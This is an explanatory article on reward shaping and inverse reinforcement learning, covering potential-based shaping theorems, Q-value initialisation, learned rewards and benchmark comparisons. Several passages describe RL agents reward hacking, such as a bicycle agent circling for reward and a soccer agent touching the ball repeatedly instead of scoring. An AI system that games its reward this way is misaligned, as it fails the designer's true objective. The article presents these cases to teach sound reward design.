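# Reward shaping and inverse reinforcement learning: when does a reward learned from demonstrations yield better policies than one designed by hand?

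## What are reward shaping and inverse reinforcement learning, and what counts as a better policy?

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns by trial and error to collect as much of a numerical reward as it can. Engineers can write that reward by hand and add extra terms that guide the agent while it learns, which is called reward shaping. Or they can record a person or another program doing the task well and have an algorithm work out what reward would explain that behaviour, which is called inverse reinforcement learning (IRL). They have tried both on cars, legged robots, simulated tasks and language models. Which one yields better behaviour depends on the task and, more than one might expect, on how researchers measure behaviour.

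### States, actions and returns

A robot has to cross a field to reach a gate. Mud lies on the straight line to the gate, and a dry strip runs around it. *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (Gammelli, Lorenzetti and colleagues, 2026) gives the standard terms for such a problem. The *state* is the robot's current situation, here its position in the field. The *actions* are the moves it can make, here one step in any of four directions. The *dynamics* are the probabilities of each next state given the current state and action. For example, a step north on dry ground always moves the robot one cell north, while a step in mud may leave it where it is. A *policy* is a rule that picks an action in every state, or gives each action a probability.

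At each step the agent receives a reward, which is a single number. Suppose it gets 10 for reaching the gate and 0 for everything else. This reward is sparse, meaning it is nonzero only at rare events such as success. A dense reward is nonzero on most steps.

The agent's aim is to maximise its expected *return*, the sum of its rewards with later ones counting for less:

G = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

The discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1. The *value* of a state under a policy is the agent's expected return from that state if it follows the policy. Formally, one policy is at least as good as another if its value is no lower in any state.

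Suppose the straight route takes four steps and the dry one six, and the mud traps the robot for good one time in four. With γ = 0.9, the straight route has an expected return of 0.75 × 0.9³ × 10, or about 5.5, and the dry route 0.9⁵ × 10, or about 5.9, so the dry route is best. With γ = 0.8, the figures are 3.8 and 3.3, and the straight route is best, although the field is the same. The discount factor looks like a technical setting, but it is part of how the designer specifies the desired behaviour. In *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design* (2023), Booth, Knox and colleagues watched experts design rewards and had them choose γ as well, for this sort of reason.

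### The true objective and the training reward

The formal definition ranks policies by whatever reward it is given, but the farmer who owns the field cares about more than that reward. She wants the robot to reach the gate soon, she doesn't want to dig it out, and she would like it to spare the seedlings beside the dry strip. These wishes make up the *true objective*, which is what the designer wants from the behaviour, whether or not anyone can write it down. The *training reward* is the number the agent is trained to maximise. The ten points for reaching the gate include no term for seedlings, so training on those points alone gives the agent no incentive to avoid them.

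In some tasks, the true objective can be stated in one line. Booth and colleagues used a small grid world with food in one corner and water in another, where the objective was the number of time steps, out of 200, that the agent spent not hungry. The objective is much harder to state for driving. In *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (2021), Knox, Allievi and colleagues tried to define just one part of good driving, progress towards the destination, as the fraction of the route covered. By that measure, a car that always stops exactly halfway scores the same as one that completes half its trips and never sets out on the rest, although Knox and colleagues would much rather use the second as a ride service.

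*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) holds that the true reward is too complex to codify exactly, so in practice the agent optimises a proxy. Its examples of proxies include rewards that a neural network has learned from human choices. The reward that IRL outputs, the *recovered reward*, is also a proxy. It is a training reward that can differ from the true objective in its own ways.

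An agent that scores highly on the training reward but fails the true objective is usually said to be *reward hacking*. This is easy to cause. Suppose the designer adds 2 points for every step on dry ground to keep the robot out of the mud. Walking the dry route to the gate then returns about 14, but pacing up and down the dry strip forever returns 20. In *Specification Gaming and a Constrained Reinforcement Learning Mitigation in a Cleaning Gridworld* (2026), an agent trained on the proxy alone found two distinct exploits without any prompting. Google DeepMind (2020) attributed such behaviour to misspecification of the task, not to a flaw in the learning algorithm, and a stronger algorithm will, if anything, find more loopholes. People can often write a proxy that reflects what they have in mind, as *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) points out,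 but they struggle to write one that an agent can't exploit.

### Writing a reward or inferring one

Designing a reward by hand involves two tasks that are hard to separate in practice. *Comprehensive Overview of Reward Engineering and Shaping in Advancing Reinforcement Learning Applications* (Ibrahim, Mostafa and colleagues, 2024) uses "reward engineering" for creating the reward function and "reward shaping" for supplementing it so that the agent learns more easily. Formally, the agent receives the original reward plus a shaping reward. The 2 points for dry ground are *direct shaping*, which rewards the agent for being in a state or taking an action and does not guarantee that the best policy stays the same. *Potential-based shaping* does guarantee this. It adds γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) when the agent moves from state s to state s′, where Φ gives each state a score. Knox and colleagues concede that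 the line between the original reward and the shaping reward is hard to draw when nobody has stated the true objective. Most "hand-designed" rewards in published comparisons mix the two.

Ng and Russell posed the IRL problem in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (2000) as extracting a reward function from observed, optimal behaviour. The data are *demonstrations*, recorded examples of a person, animal or program doing the task. Many IRL methods assume that the reward is a weighted sum of features, such as "in mud", "next to seedlings" and "one more step taken". The farmer drives across the field a dozen times, and the algorithm looks for weights under which her routes are good choices. An ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm can then train a policy on the resulting reward. If she always keeps a wheel's width from the seedlings, the learned reward may reflect that preference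 even though nobody wrote it down. It may also reflect her habit of swinging past the fence to check on it, since nothing in the recordings marks the fence as irrelevant.

*Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) treats a hand-written reward, like demonstrations, as evidence of what the designer wants. In its example, an engineer writes a reward for a robot that she expects to meet only grass and dirt, but after deployment the robot meets lava. A robot that takes the reward literally may drive into the lava. The paper's method instead interprets the reward in light of the setting the engineer wrote it for. One approximation computes how a robot would behave in that setting under the written reward, then runs IRL on that behaviour as if it were a batch of expert demonstrations. The more skilled the engineer is assumed to be at writing rewards, the more demonstrations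 the batch is assumed to contain. Since the original setting had no lava, the evidence doesn't show how bad lava is, and a cautious planner avoids it.

### Copying the actions instead

*Behavioural cloning* learns a policy from demonstrations without first inferring a reward. It uses supervised learning, with the state as input and the expert's action as output. Chrysomallis and Chalkiadakis (2025), in their survey *Imitation Learning in the Deep Learning Era*, describe the difference between cloning and inferring a reward as that between reproducing "how" an expert acts and asking "why".

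Cloning is simple and can be done entirely from stored records. Its best-known weakness is covariate shift, a mismatch between the states in the training data and the states the policy meets when it acts. A small error takes the robot slightly off the farmer's line, where there is less data, so the next error is likely to be larger. One remedy is the DAGGER algorithm, which runs the learned policy, collects the actions the expert would have taken in the states it reached, and retrains on the enlarged dataset. This works well in many tasks, but the expert has to keep labeling new states.

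Gammelli and colleagues illustrate the case for IRL with a robot that must cross a city quickly. A clone may learn to turn right at a particular junction, but it has no example to follow at a junction the expert never visited. A recovered reward might instead capture a preference for roads with higher speed limits and fewer stop signs, which applies anywhere in the city. Ng and Russell made the broader claim, quoted in The Gradient's *Learning from humans*, that the reward function is "the most succinct, robust, and transferable definition of the task". Their claim is about rewards in principle, so experiments are still needed to show whether the reward an algorithm recovers has those virtues. That is harder to establish than the city example suggests, because many different rewards can explain the same driving.

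### What each method needs to begin with

Shaping usually assumes a reward that is correct but sparse. Booth and colleagues give the typical form, 1 for success and 0 otherwise, and note that it can be hard to learn from. A robot that wanders the field at random may go a very long time without touching the gate, and until it does, every route earns 0. Shaping terms give the robot feedback to learn from during that time.

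IRL assumes that someone can demonstrate good behaviour. In the lecture slides *Learning From Observing Behavior*, Parr (2024) lists the assumption that the expert acts optimally or nearly so. Parr gives the example of bicycle riding, where people can demonstrate the task more easily than they can say what they are optimising. Parr is doubtful about using the approach in finance, where the costs and rewards are already grounded in real things.

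These two examples are extremes that leave little to compare, since a trading firm has its reward and a cyclist has only the demonstration. When a project has both a correct reward and good demonstrations, the methods differ mostly in speed and effort, because an agent that trains for long enough on a correct reward can't be beaten on that reward. In other projects, both are flawed. *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Abbeel and Ng, 2004) uses driving as an example because it is difficult to write down exactly how a driver should trade off different goals. Human drivers also make mistakes. In a task like that, the choice of method can affect how good the final policy is, as well as how long it takes to learn.

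### Five measures, and which way they lean

Published comparisons use at least five yardsticks.

| Measure | What it counts | In the field |
|---|---|---|
| Final performance | The finished policy's score on the true objective, or on the nearest thing to it that anyone can write down | Arrivals at the gate, time taken, seedlings lost |
| Training steps | Actions the agent takes before its policy is good enough | Practice crossings |
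| Human hours | Time people spend writing and revising a reward, or recording demonstrations | An engineer's week of tuning, or a farmer's afternoon at the wheel |
| Agreement with human behaviour | How closely the policy's actions or paths match a person's | Distance between the robot's track and the farmer's |
| Performance after conditions change | Final performance in a setting absent from training | Crossings after rain has moved the mud |

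Several of these are ambiguous. Most IRL algorithms alternate between updating the reward and improving a policy on it, so their count of training steps depends on whether it includes the steps spent finding the reward. Human hours for IRL should include time spent choosing features, which Knox and colleagues note is still done by hand in the traditional versions. "After conditions change" can mean moving a finished policy to the new field or *retraining*, which means keeping the recovered reward and training a new policy on it from scratch.

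Judging policies by their agreement with human behaviour favours IRL, because IRL fits its reward to that behaviour. If a hand-written reward leads the robot to a five-step dry route that the farmer never noticed, the robot's agreement score falls. *Towards an Autonomous Test Driver* (2024), a study of a racing policy, distinguishes two kinds of agreement. Open-loop similarity is the likelihood that the policy would choose the human's actions along the human's recorded lap, while closed-loop similarity is how closely the laps the policy drives by itself resemble the human's. A policy with high open-loop similarity typically does not drive similar laps unless the demonstrations cover the state space extensively.

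Judging policies by their score on a known reward tends to favor hand design. In a simulated benchmark, the reward is in the code, so a designer can train on it directly or adjust the shaping terms until the score goes up. IRL has only demonstrations to learn from. Researchers often generate these by training an expert on the same reward, which makes the expert's score a rough ceiling for IRL. Chrysomallis and Chalkiadakis observe that imitation isn't generally meant to outperform the expert, though some methods attempt it.

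In vehicle planning, the choice of measure can reverse which planner ranks higher. The nuPlan driving benchmark scores planners from 0 to 100 in two ways. Open-loop scores measure how well a planner matches an expert driver's route, while closed-loop scores measure safety, comfort and collision avoidance when the planner is in control. *Hybrid Imitation-Learning Motion Planner for Urban Driving* (2024) reports that PDM-Open, a learned planner, scored 86 in open loop. In closed loop, it scored 50 when other traffic did not react to it and 54 when it did. PDM-Closed, which chooses among sampled candidate paths, scored 42 in open loop, and 93 and 92 in the same two closed-loop tests. *Parting with Misconceptions about Learning-based Vehicle Motion Planning* (2023) had found the same reversal, with a rule-based planner more than twenty years old beating every leading learned planner in closed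 loop.

These results don't compare shaping with IRL, because the learned planners mostly trained by forecasting a human driver's motion, which is closer to behavioral cloning. The rankings also date from 2023 and 2024. Still, anyone who looked only at the open-loop scores would have picked the wrong planner to put in a car. *Towards learning-based planning* (2024), which presents the benchmark, warns that the closed-loop scores may unfairly favor the rule-based planner, because the simulated traffic follows a model similar to the planner's own.

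Some researchers evaluate the reward directly instead of the policy trained on it. Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and Brunskill (2026), in *Specifying Reward Functions for RL Without Environment Sampling*, rank 500 trajectories by the learned reward and by the true one, then measure how well the rankings agree. This avoids blaming a reward for a weak learning algorithm, but it requires the true reward, which is available in their experiments and usually unavailable in real applications. Abbeel and Ng guarantee that their policy comes close to the expert's performance, but that performance is measured by the expert's own reward, which is also unknown. For driving, Knox and colleagues saw no apparent way to evaluate a learned reward without already knowing the objective, and they suggested applying the sanity checks they had devised for hand-written rewards.

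## When does a shaping reward leave the best policy unchanged?

A designer usually adds a shaping reward so that an agent learns the same behaviour sooner, but in some early projects the reward changed the behaviour. In *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping* (1998), Randløv and Alstrøm trained an agent to balance on a bicycle and ride it to a goal. They rewarded it for riding towards the goal but did not penalise it for riding away. The agent "drove in circles with a radius of 20 ..." (quoted in Klassen's 2016 slides, *Policy invariance under reward transformations*). Half of every circle leads towards the goal, so the agent received reward on every lap.

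In the lecture *Shaping*, Parr (2024) describes a similar failure in robot soccer. The natural reward is for scoring, which an untrained agent almost never does, so the designer adds a reward for getting the ball. The agent then "vibrates" beside the ball, touching it over and over, and never tries to score. Making the added reward smaller might fix this, but Parr warns that the two rewards are hard to balance.

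In both cases the agent found a loop that gave it a net gain in reward on each repetition. *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations* (Ng, Harada and Russell, 1999) traces well-known bugs of this kind to the form of the shaping reward and derives a form that avoids them.

### A bonus for going nowhere

In a corridor with four states, numbered 0 to 3, an agent starts in state 0 and can step left or right. Stepping left from state 0 leaves it in place. Reaching state 3 gives a reward of 1 and ends the episode. With γ = 0.9, walking straight to state 3 gives a return of 0.9² × 1 = 0.81, and never reaching it gives a return of 0.

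Suppose the designer adds a bonus of 0.5 for every step right. Walking to the end now returns 0.5 + 0.9 × 0.5 + 0.81 × 1.5, or 2.17. Oscillating between states 0 and 1 collects the bonus on every second step forever, for a return of 0.5 / (1 − 0.81), or 2.63. Oscillating between 1 and 2 returns even more, 2.87, so an agent that maximises this reward never reaches the end.

Potential-based shaping replaces the bonus with γΦ(s′) − Φ(s). Let Φ(s) = 0.5s in states 0, 1 and 2, and let Φ be 0 in state 3, where the episode ends. The step from 0 to 1 then adds 0.45. The step back subtracts 0.5, but it comes one step later, so discounting reduces the penalty to 0.45 and the loop adds nothing in total. On the way from 0 to 3, the first two steps add 0.45 and 0.4. The last step adds 1 for reaching the goal and subtracts 1, the potential of state 2.

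| Policy, starting in state 0 | No shaping | 0.5 per step right | Φ(s) = 0.5s, and 0 at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Walk to the end | 0.81 | 2.17 | 0.81 |
| Oscillate between 0 and 1 | 0 | 2.63 | 0 |

The potential leaves the total reward for the walk at 0.81 but moves it to the first two steps, so an agent that has never seen the end of the corridor still gets a reward for heading towards it.

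### Why the shaping terms cancel

Ng and colleagues proved that a shaping reward of this form leaves the set of optimal policies unchanged, whatever the potential and whatever the dynamics. (The lecture notes *Reward Shaping* credit Porteus with a similar result in 1975, under the name "transformation method".) Jenner, van Hoof and Gleave (2022), in *Calculus on MDPs*, give a short proof. Follow the agent through states s₀, s₁, s₂ and so on, and add up the discounted shaping rewards:

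[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + γ²[γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)] + …

The γΦ(s₁) from the first bracket cancels the −γΦ(s₁) from the second. The Φ(s₂) terms in the second and third brackets cancel in the same way, and so on through the sum. After T steps, only γᵀΦ(s_T) − Φ(s₀) remains. If γ is below 1, the potential is bounded, and the task never ends, the first term goes to zero as T grows. That leaves −Φ(s₀), which is the same for every policy because a policy can't change where the agent starts.

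The *Q-value* Q(s, a) is the expected return from taking action a in state s and following a given policy afterwards. Since the sum above collapses for every trajectory that starts in s, the Q-value with shaping is

Q′(s, a) = Q(s, a) − Φ(s).

Every action in a state loses the same amount, so the best action is still the best. Klassen notes that the identity holds for any policy, optimal or not. A policy that falls 0.1 short of the best return without shaping therefore also falls 0.1 short with it. The identity also creates a problem for IRL, which can't use demonstrations of optimal behaviour to distinguish a reward from its potential-shaped versions.

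Parr mentions that practitioners sometimes leave out the discount and use Φ(s′) − Φ(s). When γ is below 1, these terms don't cancel exactly. In the corridor, each trip from 0 to 1 and back would earn 0.5 − 0.45 = 0.05, and oscillating forever would earn 0.26. Walking to the end would still be better, at 0.95, but the theorem no longer guarantees this ordering.

### Is any other form safe?

Ng and colleagues also proved a converse. Any change to the reward other than potential-based shaping or multiplication by a positive constant can make the agent prefer a worse policy, "unless further assumptions are made about the underlying MDP". Later summaries often omit that qualification. An MDP, or Markov decision process, is a problem defined by its states, actions, dynamics, reward and discount factor. In Parr's plainer version, for any shaping reward without the potential form, there is some MDP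 in which it changes the best policy.

That MDP may not be the one the designer is working on. In the corridor, a bonus of 0.1 per step right does no harm, since walking to the end returns 1.08 and the best loop returns 0.57. Any bonus up to about 0.27 is safe. If γ were 0.99, the limit would be about 0.02, and a bonus of 0.1 would keep the agent in the corridor forever. To use a plain bonus safely, the designer has to know enough about the task to work out the limit, and a designer who knows that much may not need shaping.

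The original converse assumed that the designer could rule out no transitions. Jenner and colleagues show that even if the designer knows some transitions are impossible, for example that a robot on a grid can't jump diagonally, potential-based shaping is still the only additive form that is safe for every base reward and for all the dynamics that remain possible. Their proof assumes that when a state can lead to two different next states, different actions could lead to each.

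Forbes, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Action-Dependent Optimality-Preserving Reward Shaping*, prove that in any non-trivial environment, some shaping rewards preserve the optimal policies but cannot be written in the potential form. Both this result and that of Jenner and colleagues hold because Jenner and colleagues require one shaping reward to be safe across a whole family of problems, while Forbes and colleagues consider one environment at a time.

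### Potentials at the end of an episode

The telescoping proof applies to tasks that never end, but most experiments run in episodes. Grześ (2017), in *Reward Shaping in Episodic Reinforcement Learning*, showed that when an episode stops after N steps, shaping adds γᴺΦ(s_N) − Φ(s₀) to the original return. The agent's choices affect the final state, s_N.

His counterexample has two exits, one with a reward of 0 and a potential of 1,000, and the other with a reward of 100 and a potential of 10. With shaping, the agent receives 1,000γ for the zero-reward exit and 100 + 10γ for the other, so it prefers the zero-reward exit whenever γ is above 10/99 (about 0.1), as almost every practical discount factor is. Grześ had earlier proposed giving no shaping reward on the final step, but this doesn't work, because a designer can build the same imbalance into the states just before the exits.

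The solution is to set the potential to 0 in the state where an episode stops, as in state 3 of the corridor, even when a time limit cuts the episode off. That state can keep its ordinary potential in episodes that pass through it. Grześ also shows that in games with several agents, the leftover term can create a new Nash equilibrium, a set of strategies in which no agent can gain by changing only its own strategy.

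Even adding a constant to every reward can cause this problem. Müller and Kudenko (2025) point out in *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* that adding a constant c is the same as shaping with the constant potential c / (γ − 1). This is harmless if the task never ends, but in the corridor, adding 0.2 to the reward at every step makes staying inside forever worth 2, while finishing is worth 1.35.

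### Shaping as a set of starting guesses

Potential-based shaping has a close relative that needs no extra reward. Many algorithms keep a table of estimated Q-values and correct it after each step. In one of them, Q-learning, the agent moves from s to s′, receives r, and changes its estimate of Q(s, a) by a fraction of the error

r + γ max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a),

where the maximum is over the actions a′ available in s′. Wiewiora (2003), in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent*, compared two such learners. One receives potential-based shaping rewards. The other receives none, but its table starts with Φ(s) added to every entry for state s. Suppose both go through the same experiences. The first learner's error is

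r + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) + γ max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a).

If we move γΦ(s′) inside the maximum and group Φ(s) with Q(s, a), this becomes exactly the second learner's error. Both tables therefore change by the same amount at every step, and the difference between them stays equal to Φ(s).

The two learners also act alike if they choose actions by the differences between Q-values within a state, not by their absolute size. The usual rules meet this condition, since a greedy agent takes the action with the highest value and an ε-greedy agent does the same except for an occasional random action. Wiewiora concluded that anyone using a table of Q-values should initialize it with the potential instead of changing the reward.

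*Automatic Reward Shaping from Confounded Offline Data* (2025) calls the conditions for this equivalence unrealistically strict. They seem mild for a table and a fixed potential, since the usual rules satisfy them. They are much harder to meet with a neural network, where one update changes the estimates for many states and nobody sets the starting values one by one. Shaping is still useful there, because a designer can compute any potential function from the state and give it as a reward.

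The equivalence also shows how a potential can slow learning. Wiewiora notes that if the starting values are below the true ones, the time needed to find a goal may grow exponentially with the number of states and actions. With optimistic starting values in a deterministic environment, it grows only polynomially. Grześ reports that Asmuth and colleagues derived a matching condition for R-max, an algorithm that relies on optimism to explore: the potential of each state should be at least that state's true optimal value.

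### The best potential and the trouble with using it

The ideal potential is the optimal value function V\*, which is the return of the best policy from each state. In the corridor, V\* is 0.81 in state 0, 0.9 in state 1 and 1 in state 2. If Φ = V\*, every step right gives a shaped reward of 0. A step left gives −0.081 in state 0, where the agent bumps into the wall, −0.171 from state 1 to state 0, and −0.19 from state 2 to state 1. The agent can therefore choose correctly by looking only at the next reward. Parr points out that value iteration, an algorithm that computes values from known dynamics, then needs only a single pass.

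Anyone who has V\* has already solved the task, so designers use approximations. In one experiment by Ng and colleagues, as Klassen presents it, the start and the goal were in opposite corners of a grid. Each step gave a reward of −1, and a move went in the intended direction 80% of the time and in a random direction otherwise. The agent could expect to get about 0.8 cells closer to the goal per step, so the potential was minus the distance to the goal divided by 0.8. They also tried half that potential. In a second grid, the agent had to collect numbered flags in order, and the potential rose with the number of flags it had. Ng and colleagues report "substantial reductions in learning time" from such potentials. Other researchers have built potentials from demonstrations.

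Even a perfect potential can fail to help. Müller and Kudenko used the optimal value function V\* as the potential in a 25-by-25 grid and varied only the agent's initial Q-values. When these were all 1 or all −1, the agent had not learned the route after 100,000 training steps. When they were all 0, it learned quickly but took much longer to become stable. Slightly pessimistic initial values, 0.01 away from zero, also removed that delay.

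The corridor shows why. Suppose Φ = V\* and every Q-value starts at −1. On its first try, an action's value rises only if the shaped reward is greater than (1 − γ) times the initial value, which is −0.1 here. Bumping into the wall gives a shaped reward of −0.081, so its value rises, and with repetition it settles at −0.81. The step right has a true value of 0, but its estimate stays at −1 until the agent tries it, so a greedy agent keeps bumping into the wall until it picks another action at random. If the initial values are too high, every action turns out worse than expected, and the agent has to try all of them repeatedly before it can tell them apart.

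Müller and Kudenko correct this by adding a constant to the potential in every non-terminal state. Adding b / (γ − 1) to the potential adds b to every reward except those for ending an episode, and they set

b = (1 − γ)Q_init − r,

where Q_init is the initial Q-value and r is the ordinary reward per step. In the corridor, b is −0.1, which raises the potential by 1 in states 0, 1 and 2. Each correct action is then worth exactly −1, the value already in the table. Bumping into the wall now costs 0.181, so its estimate drops below −1 after one try and the agent turns right. The shift changes neither the optimal policies nor the potential's ranking of the non-terminal states.

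In the grid experiments, the potential was based on the distance to the goal and γ was 0.95. When only reaching the goal gave a reward, the agent found the optimal policy within 250,000 training steps if b matched the formula. Its performance did not improve with other values of b. When every step gave a reward of −1, again only the matching b worked, but some runs succeeded quickly and others never did. The formula then gives a b of about 1, which lowers every non-terminal potential by about 20. The agent therefore gets a reward of about 20 wherever an episode ends, even at the time limit, and some agents kept returning to the spot where time had run out.

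Müller and Kudenko repeated the test with neural networks on two standard control problems. In Cart Pole, where the agent balances a pole on a cart and earns 1 per step, shifts at or below zero led to faster learning and better policies than no shaping, while positive shifts made the agent fail almost immediately. In Mountain Car, where the agent receives a reward of −1 per step until an underpowered car gets up a hill, it solved the task reliably only with b = 0 and b = 1, and did best with b = 1. Both problems are small and the potentials were chosen to suit them, so the results demonstrate the mechanism but don't show how much a shift would help on a real robot.

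A shift can't correct every misleading signal, because discounting distorts small changes in potential. With γ = 0.99, a step that raises the potential from 10 to 10.1 receives a shaping reward of 0.99 × 10.1 − 10 = −0.001, which penalizes an improvement. With negative potentials, a step in the wrong direction can receive a small positive reward. Müller and Kudenko reduce the problem with potentials that grow exponentially.

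### Potentials that depend on time or action

A fixed score for each state can express only limited advice, so researchers have extended the approach. Devlin and Kudenko showed in 2012 that the potential can vary during training and still leave the best policy unchanged, as long as the shaping reward uses each state's potential at the time the agent arrives there. The potentials of intermediate states then still cancel when the discounted shaping rewards are summed. According to Müller and Kudenko, however, this kind of shaping is no longer equivalent to choosing initial Q-values. In *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, Bahrpeyma (2026) reviews twelve families of methods that adapt the reward during training and considers the relationship between the speed of adaptation and the learner's stability unresolved.

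Wiewiora and two colleagues let the potential depend on the action as well as the state. The shaping reward becomes γΦ(s′, a′) − Φ(s, a), and the identity becomes Q′(s, a) = Q(s, a) − Φ(s, a). Because the amount subtracted can now differ between actions in the same state, the agent has to add Φ(s, a) back to Q′(s, a) before comparing actions to recover the original best one.

In *Expressing Arbitrary Reward Functions as Potential-Based Advice* (2015), Harutyunyan, Devlin and colleagues combined the two extensions so that an adviser could supply any reward function, such as 1 point for each step right or down. The agent treats the negative of the advice as a reward and learns a second set of Q-values for it, which serve as the potential. Once these Q-values settle, the shaping reward equals the original advice on average. Harutyunyan and colleagues argued that if the potential started at zero,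 the agent would have nothing to add back and the best policy would stay the same.

*Useful Policy Invariant Shaping from Arbitrary Advice* (Behboudian, Satsangi and colleagues, 2020) identified an error in that argument. The term left over from the telescoping sum is the potential at the current moment, not the one at the start of training, so the agent has to add back a quantity that keeps changing. In a test on a two-by-two grid, an adviser rewarded steps away from the goal. Over 50 runs, agents using the original method did not converge to the best policy, and more exploration didn't help. Agents that added back the current potential did converge.

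When the advice was good, though, the corrected agents learned more slowly than agents with no advice. Consistently positive advice drives the potential further below zero, so the amount the agent adds back is more negative than the amount it received in shaping rewards. This discourages the actions that the adviser recommended.

In their replacement, policy invariant explicit shaping (PIES), the agent learns Q-values from the original reward and separate values for the advice. Early in training it combines the two to choose actions, then reduces the weight on the advice to zero over a set number of episodes. PIES found the best policy in the small grid despite the bad advice. It also learned faster than an unadvised agent in a larger grid and in Cart Pole, where the advice was good. But in the small grid, Behboudian and colleagues chose how quickly to remove the advice based on its quality,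 taking 5 episodes for bad advice and 50 for good advice. A designer who doesn't know whether the advice is good can't make that choice in advance.

Forbes and colleagues later tried PIES on Montezuma's Revenge, an Atari game in which rewards are so rare that agents depend on a bonus for exploring unfamiliar situations. PIES reduced the bonus to zero by the halfway point of training. The agents did well at first, but their game scores fell rapidly as the bonus ran out and never recovered. Another method kept a form of potential-based guarantee by giving the bonus as usual and subtracting it all at the end of each episode. Because of discounting, that deduction grows exponentially with the length of the episode, and agents trained this way never scored a point.

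Forbes and colleagues therefore proposed a method that changes the bonus only where it would make the agent prefer a worse action or reject a better one. The method ranks actions by the agent's value estimates, which are poor early in training. Agents trained with the version that gradually phased in the corrections scored higher than agents that kept the plain exploration bonus throughout.

### What invariance does not give

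Potential-based shaping preserves the best policy for the designer's original reward, even if that reward is flawed. The reward for the farmer's robot has no term for seedlings, and she might try to protect them by giving each seedling cell a potential of −5. With γ = 0.9, the robot loses 4.5 points when it steps onto a seedling and gets 5 back when it steps off. Discounting makes those 5 points worth 4.5, which cancels the loss, so if the best route crossed the seedlings before, it still does. To change the route, she has to add a lasting penalty, which means changing the original reward. Müller and Kudenko similarly point out that the incentive to finish in a goal state has to come from the original reward, because potential-based shaping can't create it.

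The theorem also doesn't determine which policy the agent will have when training stops. It only preserves the ranking of all policies. Parr describes the damage from a bad potential as limited, since the optimal policy is still there to be found, but the training budget may run out before the agent finds it. In Müller and Kudenko's grid experiments, some agents solved the task while others had learned almost nothing after 250,000 steps, depending on which potential they used, even though the potentials had identical guarantees. On Montezuma's Revenge, a plain exploration bonus with no guarantee outscored several methods that had one. Even a good potential doesn't always save much time. *Benchmarking Potential Based Rewards* found only marginal gains in learning speed on a humanoid robot.

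## How well do rewards designed by people work in practice?

A designer can use the invariance theorem to determine which shaping rewards are safe, but not which ones speed up learning. Bahrpeyma found only partial analyses of this speedup. In one, Laud and DeJong (2003) defined the *reward horizon* as the number of decisions between an action and the next informative reward. When shaping keeps this number small, learning time depends on the size of a critical region of the task rather than the whole task.

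### Why a good hint saves experience

Without hints, even the best general-purpose exploration methods must visit every state in the worst case. Gupta, Zhai and colleagues (2022) asked in *Unpacking Reward Shaping* how much of this search a designer's rough knowledge can remove. In their example, an agent starts in the middle of a maze with the goal on one side. An uninformed agent explores both halves, while an agent with a rough idea of each state's value can skip the half without the goal.

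The designer supplies a guess Ṽ(s) at the best return available from each state. The guess may be wrong, but for some factor β ≥ 1, the true optimal value V\*(s) must never exceed βṼ(s). The analysis also assumes finitely many states and actions, episodes of a fixed length H, and a known reward between 0 and 1 per step. No state can occur at two different time steps, which a designer can ensure by including the time step in the state.

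Gupta and colleagues modify an algorithm called UCBVI. It estimates the dynamics by counting transitions, then plans as if rarely tried actions earned a bonus, which shrinks roughly as 1/√N after N tries. They scale the bonus by Ṽ instead of by H, the most that any state could be worth, and cap the planner's value estimate for each state at βṼ(s).

Suppose a robot at a fork can collect 10 by going right. The left path leads into deep mud, and the designer guesses that the first muddy cell is worth 4. If β is 1.5, the cell's value is capped at 1.5 × 4 = 6, before any bonus is added. Once the robot has tried the left path often enough for the path's bonus to fall below 4, it stops going left and so stops visiting any cell it can reach only through the mud. If β is 3, the cap is 12, which is more than the 10 on the right, so the guess doesn't rule out the left path.

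The theorem bounds *regret*, the total amount by which the agent's policies fall short of the best one over T episodes. Ignoring logarithms, the main part of the bound is proportional to

HβṼ_max √(S_rem × A × T),

where Ṽ_max is the largest guess, A is the number of actions, and S_rem is the number of states that the guess can't rule out. A standard bound without shaping has H² in place of HβṼ_max and counts every state. Ruling out half the maze therefore cuts the main part by about 30%, other things being equal. The rest of the bound grows only logarithmically with T.

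In simulated mazes, the agents with both changes generally had the lowest regret. The gain was large in a corridor with the goal on one side of the start and many useless states on the other, but much smaller in a corridor where all exploration led towards the goal. Poor guesses did the most harm where only a few paths reached the goal.

These results explain how a guess can reduce the experience an agent needs to learn, but they don't directly cover the shaping most engineers use. Gupta and colleagues never add the guess to the reward, and in simulations they made their guesses by distorting V\*, which a designer wouldn't have. They also observe that practitioners rarely use potential-based shaping and mostly rely on heuristic rewards with no guarantee.

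### Direct and potential-based terms on a humanoid

In *Benchmarking Potential Based Rewards for Learning Humanoid Locomotion*, Jeon, Heim and colleagues (2023) compared the two kinds of shaping on a much larger problem. They trained a simulated MIT Humanoid to run at commanded speeds and turning rates, with its arms fixed and the policy controlling ten leg joints. The baseline reward function rewarded following the commands and penalised high torques, jerky actions, joints near their limits and episodes that ended in failure.

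Jeon and colleagues then added three common shaping terms: one for an upright torso, one for a body height near 0.6 m, and one for symmetrical legs that point forward. One version included these terms directly in the reward, and the other used the same three functions as potentials. After tuning the weights by hand, they trained ten policies with each reward. They compared the policies by total baseline reward alone, so the size of the shaping terms did not affect the score.

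| Training reward | Variance between ten runs | Behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline only | 2.025 | Legs turned inward, and runs often ended early in fast turns |
| Baseline and direct shaping | 1.905 | Legs straight, average height 0.596 m |
| Baseline and potential-based shaping | 0.946 | Legs straight, average height 0.639 m |

All three rewards led to similar scores within 1,000 policy updates, or about half an hour on one desktop computer. Potential-based shaping reached a slightly higher score slightly sooner, a difference that Jeon and colleagues call marginal. It also halved the variance between runs, but this is weak evidence with only ten runs per reward, since a conventional F-test would require a variance ratio of about four to find the difference significant.

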